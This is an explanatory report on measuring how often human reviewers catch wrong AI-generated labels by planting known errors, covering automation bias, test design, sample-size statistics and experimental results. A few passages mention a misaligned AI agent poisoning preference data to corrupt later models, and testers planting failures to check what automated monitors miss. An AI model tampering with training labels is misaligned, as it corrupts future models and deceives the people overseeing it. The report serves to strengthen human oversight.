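# Planting Known Errors to Measure How Often Human Reviewers Catch Wrong AI Labels

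## What does it mean to plant known errors among AI labels?

Planting known errors is a way to measure how well human reviewers check AI labels. An organisation gives some items labels it knows are wrong, mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary work, and counts how many of the wrong labels they reject. The technique is older than AI labeling, and software engineers, airport security services and clinical laboratories have all used versions of it.

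### AI labels and the people who check them

A label is a judgement about a piece of data, such as the category of a document, a box around a person in a video frame or a score for an essay. Computers can learn from these labels. People used to produce nearly all of them. *DALL* (2026), a paper on a labeling system that includes a language model, describes a shift towards having a model, the AI labeler, produce the labels while people validate or correct them.

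Preference labels show why errors matter. To train a chatbot, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, and a judge marks which answer is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to predict which answers the judge would prefer, and its scores then steer the chatbot's training. If the judge is an AI system, its errors pass into the reward model and then into the models trained with it. Some developers use both human and AI judges. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, preference labels that people had verified guided a language model in labeling further pairs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, lists supplying reward signals among the tasks that leading AI companies are close to handing over to AI agents completely.

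Some wrong labels are mistakes. *OpenVeil* (2026) is a tool that finds people in video so that researchers can obscure them before releasing the footage. Language models drew boxes around the people in about 3,000 training frames, and one author then reviewed every frame. In a random sample, 17 of 271 boxes (6%) were wrong, most of them around boots beside an animal pen. Other wrong labels could come from tampering, for instance by a misaligned AI agent, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues list poisoning preference data as one way such an agent could corrupt later models. A wrong label already in the data is a native error, whether it came from a mistake or from tampering.

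Software can find some native errors without human help, usually by training a model on the labels and flagging those that contradict the model's predictions. This works only when most of the labels are right. It failed on the collection of 400,000 labeled documents audited in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), where errors were frequent and ran in the same direction, so a model trained on the labels learned the errors and was confident in them. The auditors concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. Since nobody can read everything, people usually do a spot-check, which means reviewing a random sample.

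Unlike someone who labels from scratch, a reviewer in a spot-check already has the machine's answer on the screen. The reviewer may therefore show automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act describes this as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system, and requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to stay aware of the tendency. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes an older definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, as when a reviewer accepts a box around a boot. In an omission error, a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer misses someone in a frame that the machine marked as empty.

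The effect can be large. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give a needed warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without a system. These participants were writing prescriptions with the advice as an aid, whereas a label reviewer's whole job is checking. That might make reviewers more vigilant, or less vigilant if the work is dull and the labels are nearly always right. The prescribing figures therefore show that the bias exists, but they don't measure its size in label review.

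### Four outcomes of a review

A label is right or wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, set out the four combinations in a two-by-two table for an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports. The same table serves for any review of AI labels. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 labels, of which 50 are wrong:

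| | Label is wrong (50) | Label is correct (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer rejects (54)** | 35 caught | 19 falsely rejected |
| **Reviewer accepts (946)** | 15 missed | 931 correctly accepted |

The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong labels shown to the reviewer that the reviewer rejects, here 35/50, or 70%. The miss rate is 1 − c, here 30%. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct labels that the reviewer rejects, here 19/950, or 2%. Beck and colleagues call misses undercorrection and false rejections overcorrection.

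Each rate uses the total of its own column in the table as its denominator, which matters for two reasons. First, a reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything, so c means little without f. Second, overall accuracy can be high even when the catch rate is mediocre, because correct labels are much more common than wrong ones. The reviewer in the example made the right decision on 966 of 1,000 labels (96.6%) but let through 30% of the wrong labels.

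### Why agreement cannot reveal the catch rate

In ordinary work nobody can fill in this table. The organisation knows how many labels the reviewer rejected and how many the reviewer accepted, which are the totals of the rows. It does not know how many labels were wrong, since finding that out was the purpose of the review. What it can compute is agreement, the share of AI labels that the reviewer accepted. If e is the share of labels that are wrong, then

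agreement = 1 − [e × c + (1 − e) × f].

There is one observed number on the left and three unknown ones on the right. If a careful reviewer checks 1,000 labels from a good labeler and rejects all 20 wrong ones, agreement is 98%. If a careless reviewer checks 1,000 labels from a bad labeler and rejects only 20 of the 200 wrong ones, agreement is also 98%. The two logs have identical totals, but the first reviewer leaves no wrong labels in the data and the second leaves 180. Rejecting every fiftieth label without reading any of them would also produce 98% agreement.

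Published checks of automated labels often report agreement. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims made in peer reviews, the automated labels matched a human consensus on 271 of 300 claims, or 90.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. This is good evidence that the labels track human judgement, though *Peerify* notes that it does not rule out a bias shared by the models and the labeling guidelines. The figure was also not meant to measure how often a person shown a wrong label would reject it.

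Statistics of this kind are also unreliable when one verdict is rare, as rejection usually is in a spot-check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether 353 comments by human peer reviewers were supported by enough evidence. They agreed on 83.9% of the comments, but Cohen's kappa was 0.06, barely above chance, while Gwet's AC1, which also allows for chance, was 0.81.

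Adding a second reviewer does not help much either. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators may overstate quality when the same machine suggestions have influenced all of them. Two reviewers who accept the same wrong label agree with each other, and correcting for chance does not remove agreement that comes from copying the same source.

A log of decisions does reveal a reviewer who never overrides the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual article on AI in software security, says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate "is not reviewing". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises similar advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. But most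 reviewers do reject something, and the log then doesn't show what share of the wrong labels they caught.

The *OpenVeil* review shows the difficulty in a real case. Its 6% is the share of boxes that the reviewer found to be wrong, so it depends on the reviewer's own catch rate. If the reviewer noticed only 60% of the wrong boxes, the true figure would be nearer 10%. We can't tell how many wrong boxes remained from the reviewer's speed or from the number of boxes removed. The review took a median of 0.6 seconds per frame across all its queues, which may have been enough for easy frames, and the reviewer removed 1,763 of 6,362 proposed boxes, so they were not simply accepting everything.

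### Planted errors and related tests

Planted errors supply the missing column total. If an organisation plants 40 wrong labels and the reviewer rejects 28 of them, the catch rate on those 40 is 70%, regardless of the labeler's error rate or how many other labels the reviewer rejected. It is hard to determine whether the reviewer catches native errors at the same rate.

Planted errors are easy to confuse with gold items and honeypots. A gold item is any item whose right answer the organisation knows in advance. A planted error is a gold item with a wrong label, while gold items with correct labels are used to measure the false rejection rate. A honeypot is a gold item hidden among ordinary work so that the worker does not know it is a test. A planted error in an announced training exercise is therefore not a honeypot, although most people who plant errors to measure everyday performance try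 to hide them.

In conventional labeling, workers usually answer gold items unaided, which tests their skill. A planted error instead shows the worker a wrong answer, to test whether they catch it when the label has already been suggested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring both, using the unaided catch rate on planted faults to indicate competence and the catch rate over time to indicate vigilance. A reviewer with a high unaided catch rate but a low catch rate over time would know the task and still be deferring to the AI.

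An attention check, such as a sentence in the middle of the instructions that tells the worker to choose the third option, is a much weaker test. Failing it is good evidence that someone is not reading, but a reviewer who passes can still read every word of two answers and accept the wrong one as better, because the flaw takes expertise to see.

In an expert re-audit, a specialist rechecks finished work without planting errors. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, one author labeled 420 items with the automated scores hidden, to avoid anchoring on them, and then reconciled the 42 disagreements. Forty of these were failures to extract a model's response correctly. This audit measured the accuracy of the labels. To measure a reviewer this way, the expert would have to re-examine labels the reviewer had already judged.

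A re-audit uses the AI's real errors, so it avoids the question of whether planted errors resemble them. But it takes a lot of expert time. If 1% of labels are wrong, an expert must check about 1,000 labels to find ten errors, which is too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The expert may also miss some errors, which would make the reviewer's catch rate look higher than it is.

### Where the method comes from

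Early radar operators spent whole shifts watching for events that almost never happened. Artificial aircraft on their screens kept them alert and made it possible to measure their performance continuously. At the start of the 1970s, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested doing the same to programmers by hiding bugs in their code. Harlan Mills of IBM turned the idea into a statistical method in a 1972 report. As Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky explained in a 1981 survey for the US National Bureau of Standards, a tester inserts known errors that resemble the real ones and uses the share found to estimate how many real errors the program contains.

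Airports adopted a version called threat image projection. The *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) describes software that showed American screeners fake images of bags containing bombs, and criticises the Federal Aviation Administration for having no proper procedures for using it and no controls over its passwords. The Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* later described using such software daily on X-ray images of carry-on bags. Airport-screening researchers Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that many countries now require it; real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them.

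Pistillo and colleagues note that clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients or face sanctions. The equivalent in crowdsourcing, where companies pay large numbers of people online to do small tasks, is the gold question. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) calls it one of the most popular forms of quality control in crowdsourcing.

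The practice has been slower to reach the review of AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have planted failures in the records of AI agents' work to see what automated monitors miss. They know of no published test like this for the human reviewers who come after those monitors, and they recommend one. The ICO's *Human review* guidance lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for ensuring reviewers' input is meaningful.

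### What a spot-check takes for granted

Rules on human oversight generally assume that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling the volume of AI output, makes this point about the EU's AI Act and similar guidance. Spot-check calculations rest on the same assumption. Suppose people review a random 5% of all AI labels. This share is the audit rate, q, and it means that any particular wrong label has a one-in-twenty chance of being reviewed. If reviewers reject only half of the wrong labels they see, the chance that someone catches that label is one in forty.

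An organisation may state a detection guarantee, the probability that its spot-check finds at least one of a given number of bad labels. The usual calculation uses only the chance that a bad label is selected for checking, here one in twenty. It therefore assumes that reviewers catch every bad label they check, though few organisations have measured their reviewers' actual catch rate.

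## How is such a test set up, and how many planted errors does it need?

To measure a catch rate, an organisation first needs items whose correct labels are settled. If experts could reasonably disagree about an item, a reviewer who accepts the planted label may be right, but the test would count that as a miss.

Items whose correct label is settled can be hard to find. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs for training and testing image classifiers, and two research groups have independently relabeled the 50,000 images in its validation set. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared their verdicts on the original labels. The original label was wrong according to at least one relabeling on 9,858 images, but according to both on only 3,008. To test a human reviewer, Guo used only images on which both relabelings gave the same verdict.

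An organisation can also ask several experts to label an item independently and keep it only if they all agree, or take the answer from a reliable record. Either way, it takes work to build and maintain a supply of items with known answers. Seyler, Yahya and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Question Generation for Quality Control in Human Computation Tasks*, describe these items, called honeypots, as a significant burden on whoever runs the task. They propose generating them automatically from a database of facts, with settings for topic and difficulty. That could work for factual labels, but not for judgements such as which of two essays is better, because no database records the answer.

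### Making the wrong labels

To plant an error in a category label, someone replaces the correct category with a wrong one. The replacement should copy a confusion that the AI labeler really makes, such as one breed of hound for another. A category drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 would usually be absurd, such as "teapot" for a photograph of a beagle, and reviewers would reject it at a glance. The new label must also be wrong for the image. About 30% of the images in ImageNet's validation set show several labeled objects, so changing "dog" to "sofa" may produce another correct label. A second person should check each planted error before it is used.

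Planted errors can sometimes be real mistakes rather than invented ones. Guo took 15 wrong labels already in ImageNet and mixed them, along with 15 correct ones, into a set of 450 items. Those errors did not come from an AI labeler, but the same approach works for any AI labeler whose past mistakes experts have confirmed.

To plant an error in an extracted fact, someone changes its value. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues started with ten tables whose correct figures experts had established in a two-step process. They copied four kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables: a figure for the wrong year, a figure for the wrong class of emissions, a misspelt or invented number, and a figure that broke the task's rules, such as the rule that it cover the whole company. Including several kinds matters because people catch some much more easily than others, so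 the measured catch rate depends on the mix.

To plant an error in a preference label, someone takes a pair of answers on which the experts were unanimous and marks the worse answer as the better one. If the AI labeler normally gives a reason for its choice, the planted label needs one that argues for the worse answer. People can find a reversal hard to notice even when the original choice was their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice on a new page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the answer they had turned down, under a heading that said they had selected it. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. That figure is not a catch rate for AI labels, because the participants had to remember an earlier choice and could no longer see the two answers side by side.

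Some native errors are missing labels, such as a person in a video frame with no box. These can be planted by deleting a correct label. Deletions are easy to leave out of a test, but they may be the hardest errors to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. Human reviewers might do better, but only a test that includes deletions can show whether they do.

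### Running the test

The planted errors go into live batches at random positions and should have the same format as the other items. An unusual file name or a missing confidence score could give one away, and a reviewer who recognises a test may take more care over it. Guo fixed the order of the items with recorded random seeds and settled the analysis before the reviewer started, so nobody could later choose a calculation that gave a better result.

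Someone outside the review team keeps the key, which lists the planted items and their true labels. Reviewers should not see it, and neither should their managers, who have an interest in the result and could warn the reviewers or give the test batches to the best ones.

The software then records what reviewers do with each planted item. Reviewers should use their everyday form, because its design affects the result. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer labels when they had to type in the right value. A test with a simple "reject" button would therefore overstate the catch rate of reviewers who normally have to supply a correction. The ICO suggests logging what a reviewer considered as well as when they override a system. This is useful because a reviewer can reject a planted error for a mistaken reason, and whoever runs the test has to decide in advance whether that counts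 as a catch.

The same goes for answers other than "accept" and "reject". Guo's reviewer could mark a label as unclear, and did so for 126 of the 450 items. Of the 15 wrong labels with a known answer, the reviewer rejected ten, accepted four and marked one unclear. The catch rate is 71% if the unclear label is excluded and 67% if it counts as a miss. The 67% figure fits a workflow in which unclear labels go into the data anyway, but an organisation that sends them to an expert might count them as caught.

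Guo also showed the reviewer 20 items twice, at least 50 items apart. The reviewer reached a firm verdict both times on 12 of them, and the two verdicts always matched. Repeats are easy to add because they don't require knowing the correct label, but they only measure consistency, and a reviewer who accepts a wrong label once may well accept it again.

Correct gold items belong in the same batches, because a catch rate means little without the false rejection rate. Litvak's best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but the test did not measure how many sound passages it also flagged. False rejections are usually rare, so the number of correct gold items needs to be fairly large. Guo's reviewer rejected none of the 15 correct labels, which is still compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 22%. Correct gold items can stay in the data without doing harm.

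### Taking the planted errors out again

Whoever runs the test must remove every planted error or restore its true label before anyone trains a model on the data. They must use the key to find the errors, not the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers catch 70% of 81 planted errors, the other 24 now have a human's approval, and only the key distinguishes them from correct labels. The simplest arrangement is to plant extra copies of items whose true labels are already in the data, delete the copies afterwards and check that the number deleted equals the number planted.

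Ordinary quality checks would probably not reveal a planted error left in the data. Wu reversed a random 10% of the preference labels used to train a reward model, and its accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A few dozen forgotten reversals in a large dataset would lower it much less. They might also do little damage, since reversing close calls harmed Wu's reward models far more than reversing clear ones, and pairs on which experts are unanimous are presumably clear. Deleting the planted errors is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, and errors that all teach the same mistake could do more harm than random ones.

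Whoever runs the test also has to remove the planted errors from the statistics. If 2% of the items in a batch are planted errors and reviewers reject 70% of them, the batch's rejection rate rises by 1.4 percentage points. This would more than double the apparent error rate of an AI labeler that is wrong 1% of the time.

### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch 21 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate, c, is 70%. But reviewers with a long-run catch rate as low as 60% or as high as 80% could easily get the same result by luck.

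The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities to give the range of catch rates compatible with a result. For 21 catches out of 30, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 85%. If the true catch rate were at the lower end, the chance of 21 or more catches would be 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the chance of 21 or fewer would be 2.5%. So the reviewers may be missing anywhere from one in seven to half of the wrong labels. Guo's ten catches out of 14 give an even wider interval, from about 42% to 92%. Even 30 catches out of 30 are compatible with a catch rate as low as 88%.

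To plan a test, one can use a simpler approximation. The number of planted errors needed for a margin of ±h at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / h².

With an expected catch rate of 0.7 and a margin of error of 0.1, the test needs 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81, planted errors. Halving the margin quadruples that number.

| Planted errors | Approximate margin if c is 70% | Items to review if 2% are planted errors |
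|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 points | 1,500 |
| 81 | ±10 points | 4,050 |
| 323 | ±5 points | 16,150 |

If the organisation has no idea what catch rate to expect, it should plan for 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. That takes 97 planted errors for ±10 points and 385 for ±5.

The last column is usually the main constraint. If 2% of the items reviewers see are planted errors, they must review 4,050 items to see 81 of them. If the spot-check covers 5% of all AI labels, the labeler will have produced about 80,000 labels before the test is complete. A higher planting rate gives a faster answer but may also change how reviewers work.

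### When 300 trials count as 77

The formula treats every planted error as an independent trial. This is wrong if reviewers differ in ability, because one result from a reviewer then partly predicts that reviewer's other results. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results from the same reviewer are correlated. It is 0 if all reviewers have the same catch rate and 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. With an average catch rate of 70%, a ρ of 0.1 means that reviewers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so many of them lie between 55% and 85%.

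If each reviewer sees m planted errors, clustering increases the variance of the estimate by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Suppose ten reviewers each see 30 planted errors, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 trials provide as much information as 300/3.9, or about 77, independent trials. The margin of error is then about ±10 points, compared with ±5 if all 300 trials were treated as independent. Planting more errors per reviewer would help little, because with ten reviewers and this ρ, even an unlimited number would provide no more information than 100 independent trials. Spreading the same 300 trials over 30 reviewers, ten each, would provide as much information as about 158 independent trials.

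The missed swaps in Wu's study were somewhat clustered by participant. If every swap had the same 91% chance of going unnoticed, about 34 of the 50 participants would have missed all four of theirs, but 39 did. Beck and colleagues allowed for a design effect of 1.25 when planning their experiment, which they had estimated from earlier annotations by non-experts.

The correction, which widens the margin, is needed if the ten reviewers stand for a larger workforce, or one that changes every few months, because the organisation has then sampled only ten people. If they are the whole team and the question is how this team performs on average, the correction is unnecessary because the differences between them add no uncertainty, and the margin stays near ±5 points.

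Responses can also cluster by item. Beck and colleagues had thousands of participants, but all of them saw the same ten tables, and only four of the seven tables that counted towards the results contained errors. The experiment therefore gives a very precise catch rate for those four errors but a much less precise one for errors of that sort in general. An organisation with a hundred reviewers should not show all of them the same five planted errors.

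### One rate for the team or one for each reviewer

A spot-check calculation needs the catch rate for the whole pool of reviewers, since any of them could be given a wrong label. This rate should weight each reviewer by the number of labels they review, which happens automatically if everyone's work contains the same share of planted errors.

A team's average catch rate can hide large differences between reviewers. If half the reviewers catch 95% of the planted errors and half catch 45%, the average is 70%, the same as for a team in which everyone catches 70%. Retraining two or three people might fix the first team but would do little for the second.

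Comparing individual reviewers takes many planted errors. Thirty per reviewer is too few to rank people, because 21 catches give an interval of 51% to 85% and 25 catches give one of 65% to 94%, so the difference could be due to chance. Estimating the catch rate of each of ten reviewers to within ±10 points requires 810 planted errors in total, or 40,500 reviewed items at a 2% planting rate. Few organisations will want to wait that long. They can still use individual results to spot someone who catches almost nothing, because 3 out of 30 is far from 21 out of 30.

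### Reading catches and false rejections together

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling right labels from wrong ones or by rejecting more readily when in doubt. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that each label gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong labels give a stronger impression on average, but some right labels give a stronger impression than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects a label when the impression exceeds a personal threshold.

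The measure of ability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The threshold is the criterion, and a lower criterion means a greater readiness to reject. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, one can calculate the two measures from the catch rate c and the false rejection rate f:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

criterion = −½ × [z(c) + z(f)]

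Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Four imaginary reviewers show how the measures behave:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| D | 90% | 90% | 0.00 | −1.28 |

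Reviewers A and B are almost equally good at telling wrong labels from correct ones, but A has the lowest catch rate of the four because A demands more evidence before rejecting a label. C is worse than A at telling them apart but catches more errors by rejecting more labels. D also catches more errors than A, but only by rejecting nine labels in ten without reading them.

If A's catch rate is too low, the organisation could ask A to reject whenever in doubt, and A might then perform like B. In the previous section's batch of 1,000 labels, 50 of which were wrong, misses would fall from 15 to 5 and false rejections would rise from 19 to 95. That change is worthwhile if a rejected label just goes to a second person and a missed one ends up in a reward model. C would need training, or a better view of the evidence, to match B.

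*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports these measures for 801 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Face recognition software would have declared every pair a match, some of them wrongly. The paper counts "same person" as the positive answer, so its criterion has the opposite sign from the one above. When the software's threshold was lenient, reviewers rejected about 91% of the wrong matches. At the strictest setting, where the wrongly matched faces looked most alike, they rejected 79% of the wrong matches but also 33% of the correct ones. Over the same range d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24, well below that of A, B or C. The reviewers did not see the software's decisions, and nine of the 12 pairs each person saw were wrong matches, which may have encouraged rejection. Labels in a spot-check are mostly right, so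 reviewers there may lean toward accepting them.

Because z is undefined at 0 and 1, d′ can't be calculated for a reviewer who rejects no correct labels, like Guo's. Edakoth and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling all their reviewers. For an individual reviewer, a common solution is to add half a rejection to each count and one item to each total, but with few gold items, the resulting d′ depends heavily on this adjustment.

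### Estimating the errors still in the data

Planted errors can also help estimate how many errors a batch already contained, which is why Harlan Mills planted bugs. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, traces the idea to wildlife surveys. Biologists catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of the tagged fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about a fifth of all the fish.

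Suppose an organisation plants 50 errors in a batch, and reviewers catch 35 of them along with 14 native errors. They caught 35/50, or 70%, of the planted errors. If they also caught 70% of the native ones, and n is the number of native errors, then

14 / n = 35 / 50, so n = 14 × 50 / 35 = 20.

The batch contained about 20 native errors, of which six remain. The 1977 report does the same calculation with planted and native errors combined. Reviewers found 49 errors, so the batch held 49 × 50 / 35 = 70 errors, and subtracting the 50 planted ones leaves 20.

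The estimate that six native errors remain is uncertain. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to derive correct confidence limits for Mills's method. In this example, a 95% interval runs from about 15 to 30 native errors, so anywhere from one to 16 could remain. Small counts add to the uncertainty because the number caught can only change in whole steps. In an example from the *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* report, a program contains 80 native bugs and 20 planted ones. If a tester finds 25 bugs and five of them are planted, the estimate is 80 native bugs, which is correct. If four are planted, the estimate rises to 105, and if six are, it falls to 63.

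The estimate is reliable only if native and planted errors are equally easy to find. If native errors are harder to find, more of them remain than estimated. Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) allowed the two kinds to have different detection rates, but their method requires knowing the ratio of those rates in advance.

A variant needs no planted errors. Two people search the same material independently, and the errors the first person finds take the place of the planted ones. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25 and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 6, or about 83. In label review this estimate is likely to be too low, because both reviewers will miss the most convincing wrong labels and their lists will overlap on the easy ones.

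Mills's estimator also takes for granted that the 14 native errors are real. A programmer can usually confirm a bug, but a rejected label may be correct. When nobody has checked the rejections, the estimate must allow for false ones. The share of labels that reviewers reject, R, is 1 minus agreement, or e × c + (1 − e) × f. Planted errors provide c and correct gold items provide f, so one can solve for e, the share of labels that are wrong:

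e = (R − f) / (c − f).

The reviewer rejected 5.4% of the batch of 1,000 labels, with a catch rate of 70% and a false rejection rate of 2%. The formula gives 0.034 / 0.68 = 5%, which is the true share of wrong labels. Ignoring false rejections would have given 7.7%.

Guo applied this correction to part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an image classifier had failed to recognise. The reviewer reached a verdict on 143 images and judged 41% of their labels wrong. The same reviewer had caught 10 of the 14 known errors, a catch rate of 0.714, and had rejected no correct labels, so the corrected share of wrong labels is 0.41 / 0.714, or 57%. The 95% interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, because the catch rate was measured on only 14 errors.

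## How often do reviewers reject wrong machine labels?

In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, people rejected about two-thirds of the wrong figures they saw. The rate ranged from 31% for figures that broke the task's written rules to 82% for figures with a misspelt number. Few other experiments give a catch rate. Studies of AI advice often measure something else, such as how close people's final answers are to the truth or to the machine's suggestion.

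### Some errors are much easier to catch

In the emissions experiment, the researchers invented the AI and wrote all its suggested figures themselves. On each screen, reviewers saw a table from a company report and a suggested figure for one year and one class of emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong.

| Error in the AI's figure | What the reviewer had to do | Share who rejected it |
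|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | Look for the number in the table | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or class of emissions | Check the row and column | about 77% |
| Number that broke the task's rules | Understand the rules and apply them | 31% |

There were four error types, counting wrong years and wrong classes of emissions separately. If each type counts equally, the average catch rate is about 67%. The same reviewers would probably catch a larger share of errors from an AI labeler that mostly garbles digits, and a much smaller share from one that mostly misapplies definitions.

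The 31% is an especially uncertain guide to other tasks. It seems to come from a single table, from the airline JetBlue, which Beck and colleagues single out for its low accuracy. A different breach of the rules might have been far easier or harder to spot. Forgetting the rules probably doesn't explain the low accuracy, since they were printed at the bottom of every screen.

Deference to the AI does not fully explain the results either. On a table from the phone maker BlackBerry, 79% of people rejected the AI's correct figure, which they would have accepted if they had simply trusted the AI. To see that the figure was correct, they had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their purchased electricity in two ways, from the local grid's average or from the contracts they have signed. On the two hardest tables, reviewers rejected a correct label more than twice as often as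 a wrong one, which suggests that they did not understand the question.

The published results also allow a rough estimate of the false rejection rate. Participants judged about 4.7 of the seven figures (67%) correctly. About 2.7 of these were wrong figures that they caught, so they accepted about two of the three correct figures, a false rejection rate of about one-third. Most of the false rejections were of the BlackBerry figure, and the rate for the other two correct figures was nearer 10%.

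Rates like these would make a live spot-check very inefficient. If 20 of 1,000 labels were wrong, reviewers with a 67% catch rate and a 33% false rejection rate would catch about 13 of them and reject more than 300 correct labels. But a real batch would probably contain a smaller share of hard items. Beck and colleagues picked their ten tables to cover different levels of agreement among earlier annotators, not to represent company reports in general.

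The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many misses happened because people saw a wrong figure first and how many they would have made anyway. The distinction doesn't affect a detection guarantee, since the wrong label gets through either way, but it does affect the remedy. If the suggestion causes the misses, hiding it until the reviewer has answered might help. If reviewers miss errors because they don't understand the rules, they need to be trained or replaced by people who do.

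### Corrections, pay and attitudes to AI

Survey organisations had the same problem before AI labelers existed. In dependent verification, a checker sees the code someone else gave a survey answer and decides whether it is right. Research on this practice suggests that checkers save effort, rely on first impressions and are lenient towards sources they like, and Beck and colleagues took their hypotheses from it.

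The results supported the prediction about effort. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and the other half only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type missed more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the correct ones.

The effect on overall accuracy is less clear. In a direct comparison, accuracy was 68% when a correction was required and 66% when it was not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). In regressions that also accounted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent, accuracy did not change. The safest reading is that the typing made people more reluctant to reject (a higher criterion, in signal detection theory) without much changing their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones (d′).

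An organisation that looked only at accuracy might therefore miss that more wrong labels get through when reviewers must correct the ones they reject. It might even see a small benefit, which would look larger in live data, where nearly all labels are correct and any reluctance to reject prevents many false rejections. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the labels and another correct those that the first group rejects.

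First impressions had no measurable effect. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but both groups performed about equally on the remaining seven. This was unexpected, because earlier studies had found that people rely more on a system if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. However, three figures is a small number, and someone who has approved thousands of correct labels in a row may have a much firmer opinion of the labeler.

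Offering a bonus did not improve accuracy either. Just before starting, half of the participants read that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the standard £1.95. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. The last explanation fits the large differences in accuracy between tables, since people who clicked through without reading would have done about equally well on all of them. If people were already doing their best, a bigger bonus would not have helped them distinguish between two ways of counting electricity emissions.

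Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic. A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The more sceptical ones caught more wrong figures and also rejected more correct ones, but they were more accurate overall. This pattern remained in the regressions.

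This does not show that making people sceptical would raise their catch rate. The study did not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Attitudes were also known only for the 1,230 of 2,784 participants who had taken the survey. The others performed much like the enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues see a particular risk when AI researchers check their own systems, because these researchers tend to think well of AI.

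Review times would not have shown which labels the reviewers misjudged. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a correct one, and they took equally long over right and wrong decisions. In the regressions, people who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors but also made more false rejections, so total time could perhaps have identified the more suspicious reviewers.

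### Teachers and wrong marks

Every figure in the emissions experiment was attributed to an AI, so the experiment could not show whether people would treat a colleague's mistakes differently. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an algorithm, and then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

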